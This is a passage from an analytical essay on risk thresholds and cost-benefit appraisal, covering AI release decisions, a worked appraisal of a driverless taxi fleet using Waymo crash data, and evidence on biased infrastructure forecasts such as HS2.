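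A limit also has to specify which dangers it covers. The United States once set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast from rocket launches, then replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million. Without a combined limit, an AI company could divide one danger into ten scenarios and keep each one under the limit. Companies also have an incentive to produce low estimates, so regulators would need to check those estimates.

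Thresholds adopted since then have mostly been based on capabilities. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but they could define these by capability. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI followed in July 2025. It is voluntary, but companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the EU's AI Act. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the code requires companies to judge whether a risk is acceptable using tiers linked to capabilities, with a safety margin for uncertainty. If the risk is unacceptable, they must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess it again.

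The code names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that this list barely mentions fundamental rights. The list would do little for someone falsely accused of fraud by an AI system.

*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticises the code for demanding measurable tiers without adequately explaining how to apply them. Companies' own documents can be even vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 7 per cent for setting a risk tolerance because its framework only implied one through its capability thresholds. The review recommends stating the maximum acceptable risk, ideally as a probability and an amount of harm. In April 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* still listed how much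 risk to accept as an unresolved problem.

### The value of waiting

Thresholds treat a release as a single decision, but a developer can often start with a small release and learn from it. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a choice cannot be undone and better information is coming, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, which economists call option value. Ordinary appraisals miss this value because they compare only releasing now with never releasing.

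Suppose a developer can publish a model's weights now, or run the model on its own servers for a year and then decide. Publishing brings £0.4 billion of benefits in the first year and £1.6 billion later. Hosting brings £0.1 billion in the first year. There is a 10 per cent chance that attackers can turn the published model into a weapon, which would cost £15 billion after the first year. Assume for now that the developer learns whether they can during the year of hosting.

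| £ billion | First year | Later | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 0.4 | 1.6 − (10% × 15) = 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Host, then decide | 0.1 | 90% × 1.6 = 1.44 | 1.54 |
| Publish now, if copies could be recalled | 0.4 | 90% × 1.6 = 1.44 | 1.84 |

Publishing now passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, but hosting first is worth £1.04 billion more. The last row shows that this advantage exists because publication cannot be undone. If the developer could recall every copy when it discovered the danger, it should publish immediately.

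Real trials are less informative. If hosting never raised a false alarm, it would still be the better choice as long as it caught at least 22 per cent of dangerous models. If it caught none, waiting would gain nothing and cost the developer £0.3 billion. A regulator could apply the same logic by approving a release in two stages.

A trial may reveal attempted misuse and near misses within weeks. It provides little evidence about the risk of a disaster without warning signs, because a year without a disaster is almost equally likely whether the yearly chance is 0.2 or 2 per cent. Vetted customers may also behave very differently from the criminals who would download the weights. Before claiming option value, a developer should therefore say what it expects to observe and which result would change its decision.

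### The cost of waiting

Delaying a release can also harm people, including non-users. A model that speeds up medical research, for example, may help patients who have never heard of it.

In the weights example, hosting brings £0.3 billion less than publishing in the first year. If the difference had been £1.5 billion, the developer should have published at once, despite the 10 per cent chance of a £15 billion loss.

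Suppose a medical model would prevent 5,000 deaths a year in the UK. If each death is valued at £2 million, delaying the model by a year costs £10 billion. To justify that cost, the delay must lower the chance of a £1 trillion disaster by at least 1 percentage point. If the disaster would instead kill all 69 million UK residents, an analyst can compare deaths directly, without money values. The delay then saves more lives on average than it loses if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than about 1 in 14,000.

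Deaths during a delay are as irreversible as publishing a model's weights, so irreversibility alone does not favour waiting. To be worthwhile, a delay has to produce information or protection. Jones notes that it may be best to postpone using a dangerous AI while safety work can still lower the risk, but the case for postponement weakens once that work no longer can. After the correction of a coding error in August 2025, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, which extends his model, found that some pause is best in certain cases.

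The benefits may also arrive more slowly than the dangers. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) compares the economy to a chain. AI greatly increases growth only after it has automated most of the weak links, whereas an attacker can do great damage by breaking one. If that is right, a short delay to a general-purpose model sacrifices less benefit than forecasts of rapid growth suggest. The argument is weaker for a tool that is useful on its own, such as one that reads scans in hospitals that already have the patients and scanners.

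An analyst should also count only the benefits lost because of the delay. If the developer hosts the medical model while it decides about the weights, most hospitals can use it in the meantime. Those that cannot send patient records to an outside server, or have poor internet connections, must wait. If hosting prevents 4,500 of the 5,000 deaths, keeping the weights back for a year results in 500 deaths, valued at £1 billion. To justify that loss, the delay has to lower the chance of the £1 trillion disaster by only 0.1 percentage points.

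## A worked appraisal of a driverless taxi service

Driverless taxis suit a full appraisal because they are the AI system closest to the road case. In this example, a hypothetical mid-sized American city must decide whether to let a company run 500 of them for five years. The prices are also hypothetical, but the crash rates come from Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs the largest such service in the United States.

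### The options and the baseline

The council could refuse the fleet, admit it to city streets only, admit it to freeways as well, or start with 50 cars. It also has to decide whether the cars may wait at the kerb between rides. In the main case, the council admits all 500 cars to city streets and lets them wait at the kerb.

Of the fleet's 3 million rides a year, 2.4 million replace rides that human drivers would otherwise have provided. The other 0.6 million are new car trips, which people would otherwise have made on foot or by bus, or not made at all. Human drivers would have covered 18 million miles to provide the replaced rides, including empty miles between passengers. The driverless fleet covers 25 million. Of the 7 million extra miles, 3 million carry the new passengers and 4 million are additional empty miles.

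| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per car | 50,000 a year | Waymo's mileage and fleet size |
| Miles with a passenger | 60% (human taxis: 67%) | Illustrative |
| Length of a ride | 5 miles | Illustrative |
| Fare | $14 (human taxis: $15) | Illustrative |
| Cars and depot | $60 million at the start | Illustrative |
| Running costs | $27 million a year | Illustrative |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 (human drivers: 3.77) | Waymo |
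| Serious ones among them | 0.01 (human drivers: 0.21) | Waymo |
| Value of an injury | $1.49 million serious, $43,000 minor | US Department of Transportation |
| Discount rate | 3% | US guidance |

Waymo had driven 170.7 million driverless miles by December 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and 271.3 million by June 2026. Dividing the difference by the nearly 4,000 cars it had by June gives a rough figure of about 25,000 miles per car in six months.

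### The crash record

*Autonomous vehicles are cost-effective when used as taxis* examined the idea in 2018 using data from 2.1 million test miles and 14 crashes, all in cars with a human who could take over. The record now covers more than 100 times as many miles, and the cars no longer have anyone at the wheel.

Waymo takes its crash counts from reports that companies must file with the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, and compares them with police records for human drivers on similar streets in the same areas. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper, uses the same method. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies of third-party liability claims, which other people make against a driver or operator. The main independent study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint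 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund.

| Study | Driverless miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million | 82% fewer injury crashes; 93% fewer that injured pedestrians, 86% fewer that injured cyclists |
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | 68% fewer crashes worth reporting to the police; 81% fewer injury crashes |
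| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | 92% fewer injury claims, 88% fewer property damage claims |

Waymo employees wrote or helped to write everything in the table except the IIHS study. That is a good reason for suspicion, but the crash reports are public and the independent result for injuries is almost the same. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, its cars would still have 74 per cent fewer injury crashes.

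The studies disagree most about San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction of 35 per cent there, but that figure covers all crashes reportable to the police. Part of the gap probably arises because Waymo adjusts the human crash rate to reflect the busy districts where its cars do most of their driving, while the IIHS researchers used the average for the whole urban area.

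The IIHS researchers also had to read each company's description of a crash and judge whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that these descriptions left out the injury in at least 18 of 241 crashes for which another field of the federal form recorded one.

Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. About 52 per cent of the driverless crashes in Jang's data involved a car with no passengers, so nobody inside it could be hurt. Among the more severe crashes, 28 per cent of the driverless ones injured someone, compared with 66 per cent of the human ones, and empty cars account for about 42 per cent of that gap. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag went off also fell by 82 per cent. Airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, so this is a fairly strong reply. Empty cars also cannot explain why fewer pedestrians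 and cyclists were injured.

A more serious problem is that Waymo compares its cars with the average driver, while most of the fleet's rides would replace rides with professional drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compares driverless cars with human Uber drivers in San Francisco. Waymo had 14.1 crashes per million miles and the Uber drivers had 15.5, a small difference based on only about 14 Waymo crashes. Cruise, a rival service that has since closed, had about 60 per million miles, so a city can't assume that another company's cars will be as safe as Waymo's.

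Critics in New York have taken the point about professional drivers further. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* puts Waymo's national rate of crashes with a serious injury or death at one and a half times that of New York's taxis and ride-hailing cars. By its own count, Waymo has had only about three such crashes. With so few, its true rate could be from a fifth of the observed rate to nearly three times as high, so the comparison doesn't show which is safer. Open Plans concedes that there is too little data for a firm conclusion, and the report's co-author told Gothamist that Waymo's own claims also rest on too little data.

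Waymo has also driven too few miles to judge its effect on deaths, as the company acknowledges. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have been involved in roughly three deaths over Waymo's entire mileage. The appraisal counts deaths as serious injuries and gives them the same value. If the fleet killed nobody, the appraisal would understate the benefit by about $3 million a year.

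### The freeway ban and the recalls

Crash rates also miss dangerous driving that has not yet hurt anyone. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways. According to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026), three of its cars had entered an active construction closure, and another appeared to try to get around highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo had already made corrections after similar incidents in May. The company said the construction incidents caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). It also paused its freeway rides in other states.

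Waymo also recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June because they might drive into construction zones (Miller (2026), *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November it issued two recalls that covered all 4,488 of its cars, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The regulator is checking whether an earlier software fix stopped the cars from passing stopped school buses (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*). Most of the reported incidents happened after the fix.

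The 82 per cent figure still holds, because it covers crashes on city streets. But the council has no comparable evidence for a freeway service, so it should leave freeways out of the first permit. A human driver who misreads a row of cones is a danger on one road, but all 500 driverless taxis run similar software and may make the same mistake. The city should therefore expect safety problems to come in clusters, and its permit should let it stop the service as quickly as California did.

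### Pricing the effects

At the average crash rates for Waymo's cities, the human drivers the fleet replaces would have 3.8 serious-injury crashes and 64 crashes with less serious injuries a year. The fleet would have 0.25 and 16.5 respectively, despite driving more miles. Assuming one injured person per crash, the difference is worth $7.3 million a year. Serious injuries account for nearly three quarters of that, so most of the safety benefit depends on the outcome with the least data.

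Crashes that injure pedestrians and cyclists account for about 18 per cent of the injury crashes avoided, a benefit worth $1.3 million a year. That amount is probably too low, because a car does more damage to someone on foot than to someone in another car. The example divides the other $6 million equally between people inside the taxis and other motorists.

**Congestion.** If each extra mile delays other people by 1.2 minutes in total, and their time is worth $20 an hour, the delay costs them 40 cents. The 7 million extra miles then cost $2.8 million a year. The delay per mile and the value of time are both illustrative. Waymo told Streetsblog USA (2026) that its empty running in California is falling as it uses its cars more efficiently, so the council should ask the company for its current figure.

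A driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, which notes that such delays rarely appear in the federal crash data. Suppose the fleet blocks ambulances 30 times a year, one in 50 of those ambulances is heading to a cardiac arrest, and the delay lowers that patient's chance of survival by 10 percentage points. That is 0.06 expected deaths a year, or about $0.9 million at the American value of a statistical life. These inputs are guesses, but they show that a harm missing from the crash data could cancel most of the gain to pedestrians and cyclists.

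**Drivers' earnings.** The replaced rides bring in $36 million a year. After a 20 per cent commission and car costs of 60 cents a mile, drivers keep $18 million, enough for about 670 full-time drivers at $27,000 each. If they need six months to find other work and then earn a combined $16 million a year, they lose $10 million in the first year and $2 million in each later year. The example assumes the commission only covered costs the ride-hailing company no longer has. All these figures are illustrative. Concern about jobs also matters politically, and City Journal calls it the main reason driverless taxis remain illegal in New York.

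**Residents.** Replacing petrol cars saves about 6,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, worth $1.2 million at $190 a tonne. Charging the fleet takes about 10 million kilowatt-hours, which do $1 million of damage at Muller's rate of 10 cents each. Depot noise and lost kerb space add an illustrative $0.3 million of harm, so residents end up $0.1 million a year worse off.

**Riders and the operator.** People who would have taken a taxi anyway save $1 a ride, and new riders gain an average of 50 cents, for a total of $2.7 million a year. Each year the operator collects $42 million in fares and spends $27 million, leaving $15 million to recover its initial investment of $60 million.

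### The result

| Group | Effect | $ million a year | Present value, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riders | Lower fares | +2.7 | +12.4 |
| People inside the taxis | Fewer injuries | +3.0 | +13.7 |
| Operator | Profit after $60 million investment | +15.0 | +8.7 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | Fewer injuries | +1.3 | +6.0 |
| Other motorists | Fewer injuries | +3.0 | +13.7 |
| Other motorists | More delay | −2.8 | −12.8 |
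| Emergency services and patients | Blocked ambulances | −0.9 | −4.1 |
| Taxi drivers | Lost earnings | −10.0, then −2.0 | −16.9 |
| Residents | Pollution, noise and kerb space | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Net present value | | | +20.2 |

The benefit-cost ratio is 1.11 if the denominator includes the operator's investment and running costs, and 1.34 if it includes only the investment. Neither ratio measures value for public money, because the city spends almost nothing, so the council should look mainly at the net present value and the table.

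Unlike in most of the examples so far, many non-users gain. Pedestrians and cyclists are $6.0 million better off, and other motorists gain slightly more from fewer injuries than they lose through delay. Excluding the taxi drivers, who lose about $25,000 each, non-users gain $2.3 million overall. An appraisal that counted only harm to non-users would leave out their gains, which are the best argument for the service. Reporting only the total would hide the drivers' losses.

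### Changing the assumptions

| Change | Net present value, $ million | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | +20.2 | 1.11 |
| Discount rate of 7% | +11.2 | 1.07 |
| Distributional weights | −1.8 | Not calculated |
| Fleet has twice as many injury crashes | +15.2 | 1.08 |
| Phoenix crash rates for both | +1.2 | 1.01 |
| Replaced drivers twice as safe as average | +1.0 | 1.01 |
| Replaced drivers 14 times as safe | −15.5 | 0.92 |

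The higher discount rate reduces the gain because the operator pays for the cars at the start, but it doesn't change the recommendation. Weighting by income does change it, by a narrow margin. The weights follow the British formula and apply only to money, with riders at 1.5 times the median income, shareholders at twice the median and drivers at two thirds of it. But riders and the operator together gain $21.1 million in money, so they could compensate the drivers in full and keep about $4 million. The council could make a compensation fund a condition of the permit.

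The assumption that decides the result is how safe the replaced drivers are. The service breaks even if their injury costs per mile are about 48 per cent of the average driver's. By contrast, the driverless cars could have about five times as many injury crashes as Waymo reports before the gain disappeared, because their published rate is so low. (Cruise's overall crash rate in San Francisco was more than four times Waymo's, so the identity of the applicant still matters.)

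The evidence on professional drivers is poor. Long Branch Mike, in *Robotaxi NYC safety case doesn't hold up*, reports the New York study's estimate that the city's for-hire drivers are about 14 times safer than its average driver. Skill probably doesn't explain all of that difference, since these drivers do much of their driving in slow traffic, where severe crashes are rarer. But they only need to be a little over twice as safe as average for the service to fail this appraisal.

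A small trial would involve too few crashes to settle the matter. Fifty cars would cover 2.5 million miles in a year. Over that distance, average human drivers would have about nine injury crashes and only about a 50% chance of a serious one. The council would learn more by asking taxi insurers for their claims records, which show how often local professional drivers injure people.

Local crash rates matter for a similar reason. Waymo's average human benchmark is high largely because of San Francisco, where human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's cars have 71 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, but a city like Phoenix would still gain almost nothing overall from this fleet because it has few injuries to prevent.

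Kerb access matters as much as either of these, and the council controls it. Streetsblog NYC (2026) cites a study in which keeping driverless cars from waiting at the kerb raised daily mileage by nearly 60 per cent. A rise of that size would take this fleet from 25 million to 40 million miles a year. The extra delay and injuries would turn the $20.2 million gain into a loss of about $10 million, not counting the operator's extra electricity and wear costs.

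A driverless mile that replaces no human driving adds to the expected number of crashes. Where the service does replace human driving, Waymo's published rates imply that its fleet could drive 5.6 miles for every human mile replaced before injury crashes rose. Waymo therefore uses the wrong threshold when it argues that its service would have to increase total traffic by more than 80 per cent before it caused a net increase in crashes.

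About one and a half additional deaths over the five years would also cancel the gain, for example if a software fault sent cars into a road crew. Waymo's mileage so far cannot rule that out. On this evidence, the council could reasonably allow the fleet on city streets if the permit provides for kerb access, a fund for drivers, mandatory reporting of mileage and blocked ambulances, and the council's right to suspend it at once. The council should refuse if local taxi drivers prove more than twice as safe as average.

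### Where the method would fail for a general-purpose model

The arithmetic of discounting and weighting would work just as well for a general-purpose AI model, but most of the inputs would be missing.

| Step | Driverless taxis | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Most rides replace a known kind of trip | Users do thousands of different things with it, and nobody knows what each would have done otherwise |
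| Amount of use | Every mile carries a broadly similar risk | One session may produce a recipe and the next an intrusion, so the number of sessions says little about risk |
| Rate of harm | Police, insurers and a federal regulator record crashes | Few victims can trace the harm to a model |
| Human benchmark | Human drivers have a crash rate per mile | Few other tasks have a record of how often people harm strangers while doing them |
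| Valuation | Governments publish values for injuries and delay | Lost privacy, false content and damaged trust have no reliable price |
| Who counts | Nearly all the non-users are in the city | Non-users may be in any country, and their incomes are mostly unknown |
| Worst case | A shared fault could kill several people | A small chance of a far larger disaster can outweigh everything else in the total |
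| Correction | The city can suspend the permit within days | Nobody can withdraw published weights |

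## How forecasts have been biased, and what corrects them

The council in the taxi example could check a company's crash rates against public records. Most of an appraisal is harder to check because it consists of forecasts, often made by people who want the project to go ahead. Transport is one of the few fields where researchers have compared forecasts with results for hundreds of finished projects.

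### The record

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the final construction costs of 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels in 20 countries with the estimates at the time of the decision to build, after removing inflation. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86 per cent of projects, and the average overrun was 28 per cent. Estimates had not become more accurate in 70 years.

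The sample isn't random. Managers with embarrassing figures have a reason to keep them private, so the researchers think the true overruns are probably larger.

*How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2005) compared forecast and actual first-year traffic on 27 rail and 183 road projects. The railways carried on average 51 per cent fewer passengers than forecast, or 40 per cent fewer including two German lines that far exceeded their forecasts. Roads carried on average 9.5 per cent more traffic than forecast. Half the road forecasts were wrong by more than 20 per cent, some too high and others too low.

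In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) extended the comparison to 2,062 public investments, including dams and power plants. The railways in their sample cost on average 40 per cent more than estimated and attracted 34 per cent fewer passengers. With those average errors, a railway with a forecast benefit-cost ratio of 2 would have an actual ratio of 2 × 0.66 / 1.40, or 0.94. They conclude that forecast ratios are typically 50 to 200 per cent too high, depending on the type of project, and call such analysis "worse than worthless". However, they had data on both costs and benefits for only 327 projects, and they mostly measured benefits by first-year use, which understates the benefits of a line that takes years to build up traffic.

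Two other datasets give lower figures for rail. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (Oxford Global Projects, 2020) uses a database that grew out of Flyvbjerg's, and *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) uses Swedish records.

| Average cost overrun | Roads | Rail |
|---|---|---|
| Flyvbjerg and colleagues | 20% | 45% |
| Oxford Global Projects | 22% | 30% |
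| Flyvbjerg and Bester | 24% | 40% |
| Eliasson (Sweden, from final go-ahead) | 4% | 4% |

The first three rows probably share many projects, so they are not independent evidence. The Swedish figures are low largely because they start from the estimate at the final go-ahead. In a second set of 292 projects, Eliasson found that estimates rose by almost 60 per cent on average between when a project first appeared in a national plan and when it was ready for construction, but by only about 7 per cent afterwards. For half the projects, the estimate rose by 20 per cent or less before construction, so a minority with very large increases produced most of the average.

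The Swedish government can drop a project at several points along the way, but it hardly ever does. In practice it chooses projects using the early estimates, which are the bad ones. (Eliasson also works for the Swedish Transport Administration, the agency that plans the projects.)

### Error, lying or selection

Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded, by elimination, that promoters deliberately understate costs to get projects approved, and seldom suffer for it. They rejected honest error because honest mistakes should go both ways and shrink with experience, and they doubted that an entire profession could have deceived itself for 70 years. Honest error does explain the errors in road traffic forecasts fairly well, though.

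The most direct evidence for lying comes from Martin Wachs, an American planning scholar who interviewed officials, consultants and planners working on public transport schemes. They told him they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered a project's forecast cost and raised its forecast passenger numbers to please an elected official. Wachs admitted that most of his evidence was circumstantial, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues did not claim final proof. Flyvbjerg's later work, including the paper with Bester, puts more weight on psychology.

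*Optimism bias in project appraisal* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) showed that one-sided errors can appear even when every forecaster is honest and the forecasts are right on average. Suppose a government has 100 possible projects, each worth £110 million in benefits. Half would cost £80 million and half £120 million, but nobody knows which. In each half, 25 estimates are £20 million too low and 25 are £20 million too high, so the average estimate and the average true cost are both £100 million.

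| Rule for approval | Projects approved | Average estimate (£ million) | Average true cost (£ million) | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build everything | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| Benefits exceed estimated cost | 75 | 87 | 93 | 8% |
| Benefits at least 1.5 times estimated cost | 25 | 60 | 80 | 33% |

Under the strictest rule, the government approves only the 25 projects estimated at £60 million each, and each one costs £80 million. An auditor who saw only those projects would suspect fraud. This rule selects the cheapest projects, even though it produces the worst overruns.

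The size of the effect depends on how uncertain the estimates are and how many projects compete. Eliasson and Fosgerau took 461 real Swedish proposals, added random errors to their costs and benefits, and picked the 100 with the best apparent benefit-cost ratios. Errors with a standard deviation of 30 per cent produced average cost overruns and benefit overestimates of about 15 per cent each. When they picked only a tenth of a larger pool and raised the standard deviation to 40 per cent, costs overran by almost 40 per cent and forecast benefits were almost 30 per cent too high. The chosen projects were still much better on average than a random selection, which is a good argument against the claim that cost-benefit analysis is worse than worthless.

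Much of the evidence for lying fits selection equally well. Selection would also bias estimates for 70 years if early estimates stayed uncertain. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggested that road estimates are better because most American highway money is distributed by formula, which gives promoters less reason to lie. But a formula also reduces competition between projects, which would reduce the effect of selection too.

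The errors in rail demand forecasts are harder to explain by selection alone. Forecasts exceeded actual passenger numbers by an average of 106 per cent, or 65 per cent if the two German lines are included. Both figures are well above anything in the simulations just described. Selection also cannot explain what the planners told Wachs.

A better test would have outsiders re-estimate every candidate project, including the rejected ones. If the promoters' figures were too low across the whole list, selection could not be the reason. Without such a test, it is reasonable to think that selection accounts for a good part of the overruns and that some of the railway estimates were dishonest.

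### High Speed 2

High Speed 2 (HS2) was to run from London to Birmingham, with branches to Manchester and Leeds. The government's benefit-cost ratios, including wider economic effects, fell for a decade:

| Date of appraisal | London to Birmingham | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | 2.7 | Not comparable |
| February 2011 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| October 2013 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| April 2020 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

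Slower economic growth reduced the passenger forecast in 2011. The analysts had assumed that demand would stop growing once it reached a certain level, in 2033. Demand would now take longer to reach that level, so they moved the date to 2043, which made the ratio fall less. In 2013, the Department for Transport lowered the value it placed on business travellers' time, after critics pointed out that people work on trains. After that, rising costs caused most of the fall in the ratio.

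HS2's cost estimates included an allowance for optimism. In 2013, the government budgeted £21.4 billion for London to Birmingham, in 2011 prices, a sum it considered 95 per cent likely to be enough. By January 2024, the company building the line expected to spend between £49 billion and £57 billion, in 2019 prices. Even after adjusting for general inflation and for the trains that the 2013 figure left out, the estimate had risen by roughly 70 to 100 per cent.

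The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, reported in January 2020 that the department and the company had underestimated the project's complexity. It also said the company had calculated its contingency with a method unsuited to such an early stage. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained that year that the department had not told it about the overspending when asked. This is evidence that officials withheld bad news, but not that anyone faked the original estimate.

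The government also asked Douglas Oakervee, a former chairman of the company, to review whether to continue. He recommended continuing, with reservations. The review's deputy chair, Lord Berkeley, dissented and put the ratio at about 0.6.

Ministers cut most of the Leeds branch in 2021 and the rest of the line beyond the West Midlands in 2023. In 2024, the Public Accounts Committee called what remained very poor value for money. Officials justified finishing it by leaving out the money already spent, which is the right way to decide whether to finish a project. But it also means that correcting an overoptimistic forecast won't stop a project that has already spent enough to make finishing the better choice.

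James Stewart's review for the government, published in June 2025, found that construction had started before the design was ready because of pressure to keep the project moving. It also criticised the early decision to build an exceptionally fast railway. The designers had planned for speeds of up to 400 kilometres an hour, which meant straighter and more expensive track.

The Department for Transport's review panel of May 2026 gave the trade-off between speed and cost as an example of an early design choice that can get too little analysis. Under the guidance, a small number of options should reach full appraisal, but the panel heard that more than one rarely does. If only a fast railway is appraised, an analyst can say whether it is worth building but not whether a slower one would have been better.

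### Uplifts and reference classes

Britain's main correction is the optimism-bias uplift, a percentage that analysts add to a cost estimate because similar projects have overrun. They take the percentage from a reference class, a group of similar finished projects. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, describes three steps: find the group, work out how its results were distributed around the original estimates, and decide where the new project belongs in that distribution.

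Suppose a promoter expects a railway to cost £1 billion, before any contingency, and to bring £2 billion of benefits. Oxford Global Projects found that railways cost on average 30 per cent more than estimated at the final business-case stage and attracted 25 per cent fewer passengers than forecast.

| | Promoter's forecast | Correction | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | £1.0 billion | +30% | £1.3 billion |
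| Benefits | £2.0 billion | −25% | £1.5 billion |
| Benefit-cost ratio | 2.0 | | 1.15 |

According to Park, the Department for Transport applied the method only to costs, which would have left the ratio at 1.54. Earlier estimates need larger corrections. At the first business-case stage, the average uplift for rail is 56 per cent, and a government wanting to be 80 per cent sure of staying within budget needs to add 121 per cent.

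Park compared British overruns before and after the Treasury made reference class forecasting mandatory in 2003. The average fell from 38 to 5 per cent, but the first figure comes from 50 large public projects of many kinds and the second from 39 transport projects. The later estimates also included the uplift, and adding a third to every estimate will reduce overruns even if nobody forecasts any better.

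A comparison with the United States is somewhat more convincing. British budgets were supposed to be enough for half of projects, and 62 per cent stayed within them. American budgets, set without reference classes, were supposed to be enough for 70 per cent of projects, but only 53 per cent stayed within them. Both figures count cost growth only after projects were fully designed, so they leave out the earlier stage, when most of the Swedish cost growth happened.

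Uplifts help a government set a realistic budget but are less useful for choosing projects. Eliasson points out that if every railway's estimated cost goes up by 30 per cent, their ranking stays the same. The Department for Transport's panel similarly thought uplifts "of little value" unless they vary with the details of each project. Promoters can also respond by lowering their estimates further, and contractors may spend a contingency because it is there.

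### Outside checks and later evaluation

An independent estimator has less to gain from a project's approval and can account for its particular features, which an average uplift doesn't reflect. Norway requires outside experts to check the cost estimates of large projects. Eliasson cites a 2015 study by James Odeck and colleagues which found that this check had greatly reduced overruns. That doesn't prove the earlier estimates were dishonest, since better estimates would also reduce the overruns caused by selection.

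Outside checks work only if somebody is willing to act on them. Eliasson therefore wants governments to investigate more projects than they can afford to carry out and cancel the worst as the estimates improve. Promoters would then have to keep costs down to avoid cancellation. Cancelling projects is politically hard because voters notice a broken promise more than the unnamed project that the money could have paid for.

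Evaluating projects afterwards is the slowest correction, but the others depend on it because it provides the reference class. The Department for Transport's panel heard that some cost estimates were based on extremely outdated information. It asked for formal evaluations of costs and long-run outcomes, including why some projects do better or worse than forecast. Poor record-keeping is part of the problem. British departments keep the original records for only about six years, so Park had to rely on an old summary for the years before 2003.

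### Forecasts made by AI developers

A developer that wants to release a model usually supplies the estimates of both its benefits and its rate of misuse, and gains from optimism about either. Even if the developer is honest, choosing which models to release based on their forecasts introduces a bias. Suppose it releases only models with a predicted harm to non-users below £50 million a year. A model that would do £80 million of harm a year passes that test only if the developer has underestimated the harm. The harm from released models will therefore tend to exceed the forecasts. A stricter limit will widen the gap, although it will also keep back more of the dangerous models.

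A useful reference class would consist of earlier releases with similar abilities, users and forms of access. Each would need a forecast of harm recorded beforehand and a count of the harm that followed. Oxford Global Projects considers 20 to 30 similar cases enough for a meaningful result. A single developer is unlikely to have that many, so several would have to pool their records.

Such a class could change an appraisal a great deal. For the hypothetical AI agent that can break into computer systems, the developer forecast losses to non-users of £72 million a year after a full release and £32.4 million without it. Suppose that in 24 earlier releases, losses averaged 1.5 times the forecast. The corrected forecast would then be £108 million, 50 per cent higher. If the baseline is right, the harm added by the release, which is what matters for the decision, would nearly double, from £39.6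 million to £75.6 million.

Only partial data on harm exist, scattered across sources such as hosting companies' logs, driverless-car crash reports and public incident collections. Developers publish many tests of what their models can do, but seldom a forecast of how many people will be hurt. Recording a forecast on release day and publishing the outcome a year later would take very little work.

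The evidence is better for the benefits organisations expect from adopting AI, because many of these projects resemble older IT projects. Oxford Global Projects has cost data on 5,303 older IT projects. The typical one was on budget, but a fifth overran by more than 50 per cent. Among the 211 with data on benefits, the typical project delivered what was promised, but a fifth fell short by 85 per cent or more. A public body that expects an AI system to save £10 million a year should therefore ask what happens if it saves £1.5 million. These projects date from before 2018, so they are better evidence of how organisations cope with new software than of what current models can do.

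When a capability is new, using a reference class can produce a worse forecast than using none. If thirty earlier models could not break into a computer unaided, they would have caused no unaided break-ins, and an analyst who used them as the reference class would forecast zero for the first model that can.

Danish traffic forecasters made a related mistake when traffic fell after the oil crises of 1973 and 1979, adjusting their models on the assumption that the drop would last. Traffic boomed in the 1980s, and the average error of their forecasts grew from 3 to 55 per cent, according to Flyvbjerg and colleagues. A record of AI misuse could become outdated much faster, since one release can change what attackers are able to do.

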